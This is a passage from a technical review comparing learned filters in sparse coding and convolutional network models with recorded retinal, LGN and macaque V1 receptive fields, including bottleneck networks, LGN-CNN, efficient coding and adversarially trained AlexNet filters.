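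The share of blobs distinguishes the models better, because some produce many and others almost none. But it also depends on details that have little to do with the theory. When Bornschein and colleagues changed the whitening method, the share changed in both models, although it was always higher in the occlusion model. They found the (n_x, n_y) plane less useful for telling the models apart. Once they had set the blobs aside, both models overlapped broadly with the macaque cells.

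Measurements of neural activity could distinguish between the theories when receptive field shapes do not. Bornschein and colleagues propose showing a simple cell two crossing lines and then each line alone. The linear model predicts a larger difference between those responses than the occlusion model does. Development provides another test. Activity in ferret V1 becomes less sparse as the animal matures, which seems to contradict the idea that the cortex is learning a sparse code. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, showed that some sparse coding models also become less sparse during training, so the ferret data do not rule out all such models.

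### What 70 selected cells can represent

A sample of 70 cells can show that a shape exists in V1, but it gives only a rough estimate of how common the shape is. If 7 of the 70 cells were blobs, the true share could plausibly be from about 5 to 19 per cent. A shape that made up 2 per cent of all simple cells would be missing from a random sample of 70 about one time in four. A few model filters in a region of the (n_x, n_y) plane where no cells were recorded are therefore only weak evidence against the model, but a lack of filters in a region where cells were recorded is a serious mismatch.

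The selection was not random either, because it deliberately excluded complex cells and cells with drifting phase. The eye-movement checks may also favour some receptive-field shapes, because the same movement shifts the phase more in cells with fine stripes than in cells with coarse ones. A movement of 2 minutes of arc shifts it by 48° at 4 cycles per degree but only 12° at 1 cycle per degree. If cells with fine stripes failed the checks more often and differed in shape, the published distribution would be distorted. Ringach does not report a comparison of the 37 rejected measurements with the 70 he kept.

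The stimulus also affects the measured shape. A small spot at the edge of a receptive field may drive the neuron too weakly to make it fire, so the map loses its outer parts. If the envelope is Gaussian and the firing threshold is 20 per cent of the response to a spot at the centre, the measured envelope is about 14 per cent narrower at half its height, and a cell with $n_x=0.5$ would appear to have about 0.43. Gratings cover the whole field at once, so its outer parts can influence a response that the centre has already brought above threshold. Ringach suggested that this might explain why the cat cells, which Jones and Palmer mapped with spots, lay to the left of his macaque cells. The same effect cannot explain the failure of sparse coding, because Olshausen had also mapped the model fields with spots. If spots made those fields look too small, the true fields would lie even farther to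 the right of the macaque data.

*Contextual modulation of V1 receptive fields depends on their spatial symmetry* (2009) mapped the receptive fields of V1 neurons with two sets of stimuli that had the same average brightness and the same correlations between pixels but different features. The apparent receptive fields differed between the sets.

Later modellers used larger collections that Ringach supplied, but they still had to decide how to classify the shapes. Rehn and Sommer plotted 146 cells. Zylberberg and colleagues started with 250 fields and could fit a Gabor function acceptably to only 116, even after relaxing their standard to allow for measurement noise. Bornschein and colleagues fitted both a Gabor function and a difference of Gaussians to 250 fields. The two functions fitted many of the fields about equally well, so they counted half of these ambiguous fields as globular when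 estimating the share of globular fields in macaques.

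## A narrow retinal output that produces centre-surround receptive fields

Most sparse coding models learn from whitened images, so they cannot explain why receptive fields are round in the retina and LGN but striped in V1. Ordinary convolutional networks do not reproduce this sequence either. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) notes that their early layers typically contain oriented edge detectors, with no centre-surround stage before them.

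Lindsey and colleagues proposed that the sequence follows from anatomy. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, report that the human retina has about 100 million photoreceptors but only about a million ganglion cells. The cortex has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres. Lindsey and colleagues trained networks with a similar bottleneck and examined the receptive fields on either side of it.

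### A two-layer retina and a cortex of variable depth

In their networks, two convolutional layers model the retina. The first has 32 channels. The second, whose units model ganglion cells, has 32, 4, 2 or 1, depending on the network. Zero to four more convolutional layers, with 32 channels each, model the visual cortex. Two fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from the whole previous layer, then classify the image. All the filters are 9 × 9 and move one pixel at a time.

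Lindsey and colleagues trained the model retina and cortex together on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories. The training objective was to classify each image correctly, and it did not specify any receptive field shape. They trained each design ten times from different random initial weights. Accuracy was lower with fewer retinal channels or fewer cortical layers.

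The "bottleneck" is narrow only compared with the layers around it. Even the narrowest version of the model retina, with one channel, has 1,024 outputs, one per input pixel, and the version with 32 channels has 32,768. The optic nerve, by contrast, has about one fibre for every hundred photoreceptors.

### Round fields followed by oriented ones

Lindsey and colleagues mapped each channel's receptive field using the gradient of its response at a blank image. In the control networks, which had 32 retinal channels, most fields in the second layer were oriented. With 4, 2 or 1 retinal channels, the second layer had centre-surround fields and most fields in the third layer, the first of the cortex, were oriented, as in the brain.

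Lindsey and colleagues measured how oriented each field was by testing it with bars of every width, tilt and position that fitted in the image. They kept the width that gave the strongest response, then divided the response at the best tilt by the response at right angles to it. A round field scores 1. In networks with one retinal channel and two cortical layers, the average was 1.56 at the retinal output, 3.05 in the first cortical layer and 2.57 in the second. Fields made of random noise scored 1.97, because some tilt always happens to fit the noise best. The retinal fields were therefore rounder than random ones. The ratio does not measure the surround, since a round blob without one would also score about 1. The evidence for surrounds is the maps of the fields, which they judged by eye.

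A single channel should have a round field because an oriented filter responds to edges of one orientation and passes on almost nothing about the others, and later layers cannot recover the lost information. A round filter responds equally to edges of every orientation. This argument assumes that every position uses the same filter, but real ganglion cells do not share connection weights.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore also trained an "untied" retina, in which each neuron has its own weights. This limits the number of neurons but not the number of cell types. Because this version has too many weights to train from scratch, they first trained a control network, then replaced its first two layers with untied ones and continued training. Centre-surround fields still appeared, so the number of neurons matters more than the number of types. When they compared the neurons' responses to 10,000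 natural images, the neurons fell into two clusters, which corresponded to ON-centre and OFF-centre fields.

Another variant tested whether oriented fields appear in the third layer simply because of its position in the network. The LGN has about as many neurons as the retina has outputs, so Lindsey and colleagues added a second narrow layer after the first. Both narrow layers developed centre-surround fields, and oriented fields appeared only in the next layer, where the number of channels rose to 32. They concluded that the fields change shape because the number of neurons increases between the LGN and V1.

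Oriented units in the first cortical layer drew mainly on centre-surround units lying along their preferred edge, an arrangement that resembled the one Hubel and Wiesel had proposed. Most units in this layer behaved like simple cells. To check this, Lindsey and colleagues computed each unit's gradient at several random images instead of a blank one. The gradient is the same at every image for a linear unit but changes with the image for a complex cell. This variation about doubled from the retinal output to the first cortical layer, and more than doubled again in the second, where most units behaved like complex cells. Since V1 contains both simple and complex cells, it corresponds to more than one layer of the network.

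The model is less realistic before the bottleneck. Its first retinal layer had no clear structure, whereas in the real retina the bipolar cells, which feed the ganglion cells, already have surrounds, according to *The Standard Model of the Retina* (2025). The result also depended on the model having a cortical convolutional layer. Without one, the retinal fields varied from one training run to the next and were hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues compared their units with textbook types of receptive field, but did not test whether the sizes of the centres, the strengths of the surrounds or the proportions of different fields matched recorded cells. Ringach's data allow that kind of comparison for V1.

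### Cortical depth and the linearity of the retina

Lindsey and colleagues also found that retinal responses in the narrow networks became more linear as the cortex gained layers. To measure linearity, they fitted a weighted sum of pixels to each retinal unit's responses to 8,000 images and tested it on 2,000 others. With one channel and the deepest cortex, the weighted sum explained 90 per cent of the variance. With 32 channels the trend disappeared, and linearity peaked at one cortical layer.

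Their explanation is that a retina followed by few layers has to begin sorting images into categories itself, which takes nonlinear processing and discards information. With many layers after it, the retina can pass the image on more or less intact. Two measurements support this. A linear decoder reconstructed the image from the retinal output more accurately when the cortex was deep, and a linear classifier separated the object categories better when the cortex was shallow. The more linear of a single retina's four channels also separated the categories less well.

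When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the nearly linear retina with its best linear approximation and retrained the cortex, the first cortical layer still separated the categories much better than the first layer of a network without a bottleneck. They suggest that the benefit came largely from whitening.

Lindsey and colleagues predicted from these results that small animals with simple visual systems should have retinas full of nonlinear feature detectors, while primate retinas should be mostly linear. The most common ganglion cell in the mouse, at 13 per cent of the total, seems to detect predators overhead. The most common in primates is the midget cell, which is roughly linear and makes up half of all ganglion cells and more than 95 per cent of those in the central retina. But primates also have nonlinear cells, such as parasol cells, and Lindsey and colleagues called for recordings of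 complete populations from several species before drawing firm conclusions.

Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, tested the effect of depth without a bottleneck by training ten networks at each depth from two to five layers on colour CIFAR-10. The five-layer network was LeNet-5, a small classifier from the 1990s with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, and Slapik removed layers from it to make the shallower ones. The first layer, with six 5 × 5 filters, represented the retina.

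Filters in the two-layer networks were more selective than those in deeper networks. Their responses had higher kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a filter responds strongly to a few images and weakly to the rest. They also favoured one object category more, although the difference from three-layer networks was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). Slapik measured the dimensionality of the whole first layer with the participation ratio,

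$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the responses along their $i$-th principal direction. If three directions have equal variance and the others none, the ratio is 3. If one direction has nearly all the variance, it is close to 1. The two-layer networks had the highest dimensionality, and a linear classifier read object categories from their first layer more accurately than from that of deeper networks. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which can use nonlinear boundaries, did better on the deeper networks.

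These findings agree with those of Lindsey and colleagues, but part of the agreement follows from the design. In a two-layer network, the layer after the filters is the classifier, which takes weighted sums of their responses, so training directly favours filters whose responses a weighted sum can separate into classes. The statistical tests compare the two-layer network with each deeper one, so they show that the shallowest network differs but not that selectivity falls steadily with depth. A first-layer unit is only a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so it cannot become a nonlinear feature detector like those in a mouse retina.

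Later recordings from two species suggest that the prediction is too simple. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024) showed isolated marmoset and mouse retinas natural images that moved to mimic the animals' gaze. They compared four cell types in each species and found very similar behaviour. In both species, a model that sums the outputs of small nonlinear subunits predicted most types' responses to natural images better than a linear receptive field did. Virgili and Marre likewise point to strongly nonlinear processing in primate retinas. However, comparing four types per species cannot show whether the overall proportion of linear cells differs, and the marmoset data came from the peripheral retina, where midget cells are less dominant than in the centre.

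### Efficient coding as an explanation of the surround

An older theory, efficient coding, derives centre-surround fields without any object recognition. It assumes that the retina should send as much information as possible through the optic nerve with limited resources. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so sending the brightness of each point separately wastes capacity. *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields* describes a version of the theory in which the surround predicts the brightness at the centre, so the cell signals mainly the difference.

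The argument is easiest to follow in terms of spatial frequency. If images have power $S(f)$ at frequency $f$, and a receptive field multiplies that frequency by $H(f)$, the output has power

$$P(f)=|H(f)|^2\,S(f).$$

In natural images, $S(f)$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$. To remove the correlations, $P(f)$ must be the same at every frequency, so $|H(f)|$ must grow in proportion to $f$. A pattern at 4 cycles per degree has a sixteenth of the power of one at 1 cycle per degree and therefore needs four times the gain. Uniform light has zero frequency and should produce no response, so the surround must cancel the centre. At high frequencies, photoreceptor noise becomes stronger than the image and more gain would mainly amplify the noise, so the best $|H(f)|$ falls again. This filter passes a middle band of frequencies, as a difference of Gaussians does.

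This calculation fixes the gain at each frequency but does not determine the shape of the receptive fields. *A Simple Model of Optimal Population Coding for Sensory Systems* shows that many sets of filters are equally efficient. Let the rows of a matrix $W$ be the filters, and let $Q$ be any rotation. The filters in $QW$ can look very different from those in $W$, yet their outputs carry the same information with the same total power. A randomly chosen solution generally looks unstructured. Of the extra constraints the paper tries, including sparse weights and sparse responses, only the requirement that each filter cover a small area produces centre-surround fields.

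Convolutional networks limit the area of the image that each unit can receive input from. In Lindsey and colleagues' network, this area is at most 17 × 17 pixels for a unit at the retinal output. But their control network had the same limit and developed oriented fields, so small filters alone are not enough to produce centre-surround fields.

Noise is another possible cause. Karklin and Simoncelli (2011), in *Efficient Coding of Natural Images with a Population of Noisy Linear-Nonlinear Neurons*, optimised a model population to transmit natural images with limited metabolic energy use. With noise, it learned ON-centre and OFF-centre fields, and the OFF cells were smaller and more numerous, as in the primate retina. Without noise, the fields were oriented. Lindsey and colleagues tried to reproduce this by adding noise to the images and a penalty on retinal activity, but without a bottleneck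 their network's fields stayed oriented. This shows that noise and an activity penalty do not produce round fields in every network, but it does not refute the noise explanation, because the two models differ in many other ways.

Whitening, which removes correlations from the input, connects several of these results. *Network Deconvolution* (2019) describes a method that whitens the input to each layer of a convolutional network, and the resulting kernels strongly resemble centre-surround fields even without a narrow layer. A centre-surround filter is therefore good evidence that a network reduces correlations between pixels, but weak evidence about why it does so. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) reports that the same kind of narrow layer also produces units that respond in opposite ways to different colours.

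Efficient coding has the advantage that researchers have tested it against recorded cells. *Efficient coding of spatial information in the primate retina* (2012) found that a population of ganglion cells transmitted spatial information with 80 per cent of the efficiency of an optimal model. Cells of the same type were about 30 per cent redundant in both the retina and the model, so an efficient retina need not remove every correlation. Jun, Field and Pearson (2021) also used the theory to derive how the grids of ON and OFF cells should lie relative to each other, in *Scene statistics and noise determine the relative arrangement of receptive field mosaics*.

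Other recordings cast doubt on the surround's role in decorrelation. Pitkow and Meister (2012), in *Decorrelation and efficient coding by retinal ganglion cells*, found that the spike trains of ganglion cells were less correlated than the image, but that most of this reduction came from nonlinear processing rather than the receptive fields. Karamanlis and colleagues found large differences between cell types in the marmoset. Neighbouring OFF midget cells responded largely independently, while pairs of ON parasol cells were almost as correlated as the pixels in the video. ON parasol cells were also the most reliable type, so their correlations are unlikely to serve to average out noise.

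Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, estimated the receptive fields of 172 marmoset cells from responses to white noise and to natural movies. In all four groups of cells, the surround was stronger under natural movies, as the theory predicts for a stimulus with strong correlations. When they passed the movies through the measured fields, however, the surrounds contributed significantly to whitening only in ON parasol cells, whose responses Karamanlis and colleagues found most correlated. The two results are compatible, because Karamanlis and colleagues traced the correlations to nonlinear pooling within the receptive field, which a linear map does not capture. A cell's receptive field can therefore have the shape that efficient coding predicts even if its spikes remain redundant.

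The number of cell types is harder to explain. *The Standard Model of the Retina* argues that reducing redundancy requires only two types of ganglion cell, one ON and one OFF, while the retina has about 40. Virgili and Marre give at least 32 for the mouse and 23 to 32 for the macaque, and suggest that many types exist because different behaviours need different information. Lindsey and colleagues' bottleneck networks do not resolve this, since they had at most four retinal channels.

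### Uneven sampling across the visual field

Real ganglion cells are also packed much more densely at the centre of gaze than towards the edge of the visual field, whereas a convolutional network samples the whole image evenly. To test what uneven sampling contributes, da Costa, Kornemann and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural networks develop major organizational principles of early visual cortex*, put a fixed resampling layer in front of CORnet-Z, a network whose four convolutional layers stand for V1, V2, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex. The layer enlarges the middle of each photograph and compresses the rest according to a formula for ganglion cell density. If the photograph extends 10° from its centre, the central 0.9° fills half the radius of the resampled image.

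After training on ten categories of photographs, the network reproduced three trends with eccentricity, the distance from the centre of gaze. Farther out, the V1 layer had fewer units per degree, larger receptive fields and a preference for lower spatial frequencies. Receptive-field size grew by 0.073° per degree of eccentricity in the V1 layer, 0.133° in V2 and 0.230° in V4, compared with 0.042°, 0.119° and 0.199° in monkeys. The slopes increase from V1 to V4 in both, but the network's V1 slope is about 1.7 times the monkey slope. Because the network applies the same filters at every position, these trends come from the resampling and provide little evidence about the shapes of the learned filters.

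The V1 layer also responded more strongly to fine gratings whose stripes pointed towards the centre of gaze, a bias known from primate cortex. The bias arose because resampling moves each grating into the range of frequencies that the filters can detect at some places and out of it at others. Da Costa and colleagues had expected the bias for a different reason. Resampling bends lines that do not point to the centre, and a straight-striped filter should respond less to a bent line, but the learned filters responded to curved lines about as well as to straight ones. With coarse gratings the bias reversed, and they predict that brain scans will show the same reversal in primates. Earlier experiments typically used gratings of at least 3 cycles per degree, which are too fine to reveal it.

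## A one-filter layer as a model of the LGN

In Lindsey and colleagues' networks, the narrow layer came after a layer of 32 filters, so its round receptive fields depended on two layers of weights. Bertoni, Citti and Sarti (2019), in *LGN-CNN*, narrowed the first layer instead. Their network passes a greyscale image through one 7 × 7 filter and a ReLU, then through an ordinary layer of 64 filters. The single filter stands for the LGN and the 64-filter layer for V1. Because the single filter acts on pixels, one can compare its weights directly with the formula for an LGN receptive field.

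### The shape of the learned filter

The extra layer adds 49 weights and leaves the image size unchanged. Bertoni and colleagues trained the network to classify photographs from STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images in ten categories. They rotated each photograph by five random angles and cut out a 64 × 64 square, which gave 25,000 images with little bias towards any orientation. With four convolutional layers after the front filter, the network classified 70.41 per cent of the test images correctly, averaged over ten trainings.

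After training, the front filter had a correlation of 95.21 per cent with an ON-centre Laplacian of a Gaussian. This does not show that the filter's centre and surround balance, as they must in a Laplacian of a Gaussian, because adding a constant to all the weights leaves the correlation unchanged. It does not even show that the filter has a surround. On a 7 × 7 grid, a plain Gaussian bump 0.7 pixels wide has no negative weights, but its correlation with a Laplacian of a Gaussian of width σ = 1 pixel is about 95 per cent.

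A test with visual illusions gives better evidence of a surround. Bertoni and colleagues filtered an image and reconstructed it with an approximate inverse of the filter. In one illusion, two squares of a checkerboard have the same grey value, −0.50 on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), but the square in a shadow looks lighter. In the reconstruction, the square outside the shadow was −0.60 and the one inside was 0.23. A true Laplacian of a Gaussian gave −0.66 and 0.02. A shadow is mostly a gradual change in brightness, which a filter with a balanced surround barely transmits but a bump without a surround would transmit.

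To measure how round the filter was, they averaged copies of it rotated by every whole number of degrees and correlated the original with this average. The square of the correlation is roughly the share of the filter's variance that depends only on distance from the centre. A 7 × 7 filter of random weights would have a correlation of about 40 per cent. They repeated the measurement with a deeper network and with different strengths of L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights:

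| Convolutional layers after the front filter | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.02 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.04 | Penalty 0.045 | Penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 88.3% | 97.2% | 93.1% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 95.4% |
| Eight | 85.4% | 90.8% | 91.4% | 92.6% | 94.8% | 94.1% |

The filter was fairly round at every setting, but with the weakest penalty in the deeper network, more than a quarter of its variance was not circularly symmetric. The 95.21 per cent match with the Laplacian of a Gaussian comes from the setting that gave the roundest filter.

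The filter became round even without rotated training images, with a correlation of 93.92 per cent with the circular average and 93.77 per cent with the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Rotating the images by quarter turns gave 94.16 and 93.68 per cent, and rotating them by random angles gave 97.15 and 95.21 per cent.

When Bertoni and colleagues gave the front layer two filters, one became ON-centre and the other OFF-centre. Photographs contain many contours, so one might have expected two oriented filters. The ReLU suggests a reason for the pair. After a single filter, it discards every negative response, and with it much of the information about places darker than their surroundings. A second filter of opposite sign preserves that half. If $x$ is the response of the first filter and $-x$ that of the second, then

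$$\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)=x,$$

so the next layer can recover the full signed response by subtraction. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, use the same identity in a hand-built model of the retina and LGN, where one signed channel replaces each pair of ON and OFF cells.

### The symmetry argument

Lindsey and colleagues explain round fields by the information an oriented filter would lose, while Bertoni and colleagues argue from symmetry. If rotating the filter never changes the training error, and exactly one filter has the lowest error, that filter must be round, because otherwise a rotated copy would be a different filter with the same error.

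They prove the result for a much simpler network, which has one filter $\Psi$, a ReLU and a sum over all positions $z$:

$$F(I,\Psi)=\int \max\big(0,\,(I*\Psi)(z)\big)\,dz.$$

Here $I$ is the image and $*$ denotes convolution. Training minimises the average of $|F(I,\Psi)-y(I)|$, where $y(I)$ is the label of the image. Rotating the filter by some angle has the same effect as rotating the image by the opposite angle and then rotating the response map. Rotating the map does not change the sum over positions, so if the training set contains every rotated copy of each image with the same label, rotating the filter does not change the average error.

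The second step, that only one filter has the lowest error, is weaker. The proof derives it from convexity, meaning a bowl shape, but the absolute difference between a convex function and a label need not be convex. For an image of one pixel with brightness 1 and label 1, and a filter with one weight $w$, the error is $|\max(0,w)-1|$. It stays at 1 for all negative $w$ and then falls to 0 at $w=1$, which a convex function cannot do. Even a convex function can reach its minimum at many points. *Lie Symmetries in Cortical Inspired CNNs* (Bertoni, 2022) restates the theorem with a smoothed ReLU, but the absolute value causes the same problem.

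If the minimum is not unique, a symmetric problem need not have a symmetric solution. The function $(x^2+y^2-1)^2$ is unchanged by rotation about the origin, but its minima form a circle around the origin, so a rotation moves each of them. A network might likewise do equally well with a vertically striped filter or a horizontally striped one. Bertoni and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that the minimum is not unique for a general network, so their theorem does not explain the round filter they found in their experiments after training.

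They also trained a network similar to the simplified one, with a single 13 × 13 filter, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, to tell pictures of handwritten digits from pictures of clothes. It reached 98.55 per cent accuracy, and its filter was close to a plain Gaussian. They had expected no surround, because the network has no later layers to analyse contours. A filter can therefore become round without developing a surround, and a symmetry argument can explain only the roundness.

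### Gabor fits in the next layer

To compare the second layer with V1, Bertoni and colleagues trained two smaller networks, identical except that one had the front filter and its ReLU. They fitted Gabor functions to the filters in the layer that stands for V1, which is the second layer of the network with the front filter and the first layer of the control. The mean correlation between the filters and their fits was 93.50 per cent with the front filter and 71.62 per cent in the control.

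They then plotted both sets of filters in the (n_x, n_y) plane beside Ringach's macaque cells. They fitted two connected lines to each set, the first starting at the origin and fitted to the points nearest it, and the second fitted to the rest. The control's filters were often wider across their stripes than along them, whereas the filters behind the front layer were longer along their stripes, as in the macaque. Bertoni calls the slopes for these filters and for the monkey data "quite close".

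Before fitting, Bertoni and colleagues convolved each second-layer filter with the front filter, which turns it into a pattern of pixels, but they fitted the control's filters as they were. They explain that the control's filters already act on the image, so a fair comparison needs the equivalent pattern for the other network. That is reasonable, since Ringach's maps also describe what a V1 cell responds to in the image, not how it weights its LGN inputs.

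But the convolution also smooths the filters, and a Gabor function fits smooth patterns more easily. If a filter's weights were pure noise, neighbouring weights would be uncorrelated, but convolving them with a Laplacian of a Gaussian of width σ = 1 pixel would raise the correlation to about 0.4. An unknown part of the rise from 71.62 to 93.50 per cent may therefore come from this processing and not from what the network learned. Convolving the control's filters with the same front filter would have separated the two effects, but the paper does not report this test.

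Smoothing can also change the slope. A Laplacian of a Gaussian blurs a pattern with a Gaussian and then takes second derivatives. The blur adds the same variance to the envelope in both directions. For example, a blur of 1 pixel turns an envelope 2 pixels wide across the stripes and 1 pixel along them into one that is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ by $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, which raises $n_y/n_x$ from 0.5 to 0.63. The convolution also enlarges the grid from 11 × 11 to 17 × 17, so less of a long field is cut off. But blurring alone cannot raise the ratio above 1, so it probably does not explain all of the difference if the filters are much longer along their stripes.

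The composed pattern also leaves out the ReLU between the two layers. Suppose the front filter's responses at two neighbouring positions are 1 and −1, and a second-layer unit gives both a weight of 1. The composed pattern gives a total input of 0. In the network, with biases of zero, the ReLU removes the −1 and the input is 1. The photographic negative of the image produces −1 and 1, so the input is again 1. The unit responds equally to a pattern and its negative, as a complex cell does, but the composed pattern gives an input of 0 for both.

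The composed pattern is still a fair counterpart to Ringach's maps. With Gaussian noise as the stimulus, the front filter is active equally often at every position, so the ReLU only scales the average that reverse correlation would find for the unit's total input. But Ringach mapped only cells he had first classified as simple, and Bertoni and colleagues did not test whether their units behaved like simple cells.

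The slope of a fitted line gives the typical ratio of length to width, but not where along the line the points lie. Points at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2) have the same slope as points at (0.6, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.8), although the first two are blobs and the others have several stripes. Ringach found that sparse coding produced too few blobs, a failure that a slope could not detect. A distance between the two-dimensional distributions, tested against the distance expected between random samples, would compare both shape and frequency. The slope also depends on which variable is on which axis. *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* had to swap its two axes to match Ringach's convention, which turns a slope of 2 into one of 0.5. The formula in *LGN-CNN* follows Ringach's convention, so swapped axes do not explain the direction of its result.

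### The 2021 follow-up and the loss of round filters

The follow-up, *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, placed a single 11 × 11 filter in front of a deeper network trained on greyscale CIFAR-10. The front filter again resembled a Laplacian of a Gaussian, with a correlation of 93.67 per cent. The next layer had 64 filters of 7 × 7, and Gabor functions fitted them with a mean correlation of 89.14 per cent. The paper does not describe convolving these filters with the front filter before fitting them, so good fits do not seem to depend on that step. But it reports no corresponding correlation for a network without the front filter, and a Gabor function's eight parameters can fit the 49 weights of a 7 × 7 filter more easily than the 121 weights of an 11 × 11 filter.

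The front filter also changed which kinds of filter the next layer learned. Without it, the layer learned both oriented filters and round, Gaussian-like ones. Adding the front filter eliminated the round ones, although some of the remaining filters had more complex shapes that were neither round nor Gabor-like. The evidence is a pair of pictures, with no count or measure of orientation for either layer. Bertoni had expected the change because the front filter already does what a round filter would do.

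The follow-up presents this as separating the LGN's role from V1's, but it makes the layer less like V1 in one respect. Some of Ringach's cells have round fields, and a layer with only oriented filters has no counterpart to them, because an oriented filter stays oriented when convolved with a round one.

The follow-up network also learned lateral connections, which let one filter's response add to or subtract from the responses of nearby filters. For the filter whose connections the paper plots, they strengthened responses to similar orientations at the same position and weakened responses to different ones. Across positions, they linked filters whose preferred edges would lie on the same smooth curve. This agrees with models of horizontal connections in V1 and with how edges occur together in photographs, but the paper did not compare the learned connections with measured ones.

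### Later networks with a centre-surround stage

Later work tested centre-surround filters on broader measures of similarity to V1. Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, added differences of Gaussians with learnable widths to a quarter of the 3 × 3 convolutions in an early stage of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The stage's tuning matched that of macaque V1 with a score of 0.786 with the added filters and 0.805 without them, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. The score for surround modulation, the effect of stimuli around the receptive field on a neuron's response, fell from 0.820 to 0.773. This is not a direct test of the LGN-CNN design, because the filters were inside the stage that represents V1 rather than before it.

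Piper and colleagues put the centre-surround stage first and chose its settings to reproduce average properties of recorded LGN neurons. The stage improved the match with V1 on most standard tests, but the same network without it predicted recorded V1 responses better. The stage also adjusts to overall brightness and contrast and adds noise, so the improvement need not come from the round filters. Because the V1 stage that follows consists of fixed Gabor functions, the experiment cannot show whether an LGN-like layer changes the filters a network learns.

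A network can learn round filters without a separate LGN-like layer. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) studies networks in which each spatial filter processes a single channel, as the front filter of LGN-CNN does with a greyscale image. Clustering millions of such filters from all layers produced a few classes that resemble Gaussians and their derivatives.

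## One AlexNet first layer trained in three ways

The training objective can change a network's early filters even when the wiring stays almost the same. Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli tested this in an appendix to *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, where they compared the learned first-layer filters of three networks with Ringach's macaque data. All three networks used the first layer of AlexNet, which has 64 filters of 11 × 11 pixels that move 4 pixels at a time.

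### Supervised, adversarial and layerwise training

The first network is the standard AlexNet, trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 categories. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) trained the second network adversarially on the same categories.

Adversarial training addresses a weakness of ordinary classifiers, which fail on images that someone has altered very slightly in order to mislead them. The standard AlexNet labelled 56.52 per cent of the test photographs correctly, but only 0.18 per cent after such alterations. Adversarial training solves

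$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\Delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ holds the network's weights, $x$ is an image, $y$ its label and $L$ the classification error. For each training image, the procedure takes seven small steps to find a change $\Delta$ that makes the error as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. Chen and colleagues set the limit $\varepsilon$ to 3. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers, so a change of that length, spread evenly, alters each number by $3/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx0.008$. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this is about 2 of the usual 255 steps. The resulting network classified 22.27 per cent of the altered images correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 39.83 per cent.

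This procedure should favour coarse filters. A change of length $\varepsilon$ in the input can shift a filter's weighted sum by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|$, whether its stripes are fine or coarse. Natural images have less contrast at fine scales, so the same shift is larger relative to a fine filter's signal.

Chen and colleagues found smoother filters after adversarial training, with edge detectors that were often black and white where the standard network's were colourful. They measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. Its average over the convolutional layers fell from 110.20 to 63.59 in AlexNet and from 36.53 to 22.79 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly, from 18.35 to 19.96, in ResNet-50. Total variation also halves if every weight halves, so it compares smoothness reliably only between filters of equal strength. A test with noisy photographs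 avoids this problem. Noise made the first-layer response maps of the standard AlexNet rougher but barely changed those of the adversarially trained one. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) and *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) also report smoother first-layer filters in networks with 3 × 3 kernels.

The third network learned without labels, one layer at a time. For the first layer, Parthasarathy and colleagues cut a 56 × 56 patch from the middle of a photograph and took two random crops from it, each covering 60 to 90 per cent of its area. They resized both crops to 48 × 48 pixels, varied their brightness and contrast a little, and added noise to one of them. The layer then had to minimise

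$$L=\sum_{k}\big(c_{kk}-1\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}c_{ij}^2,$$

a formula known as the Barlow Twins loss. Here $c_{ij}$ is the correlation, over many patches, between output $i$ for one crop and output $j$ for the other. (The outputs come from a small extra network that sits on top of the layer during training only.) The first sum is small when each output responds alike to both crops. The second is small when different outputs are uncorrelated, which stops them all from becoming copies of one another. The second layer has its own loss on larger patches, and its errors never reach the first layer, so nothing about objects influences the first-layer filters.

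The noise probably discourages fine filters, much as the adversarial changes do, because a filter that mostly picks up noise cannot respond similarly to a noisy crop and a clean one. The paper's ablations vary the patch size, the cropping strength and the loss, but not the noise, so they do not show its effect. Unlike the standard AlexNet, the layerwise network also normalises its responses and blurs them before pooling, so the three networks differ in architecture as well as training.

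### Filter shapes and phases beside the macaque data

Parthasarathy and colleagues converted every filter to grey, fitted a Gabor function to each by minimising the squared error, and discarded those with poor fits. They then plotted the folded phases and the positions in the (n_x, n_y) plane over Ringach's data.

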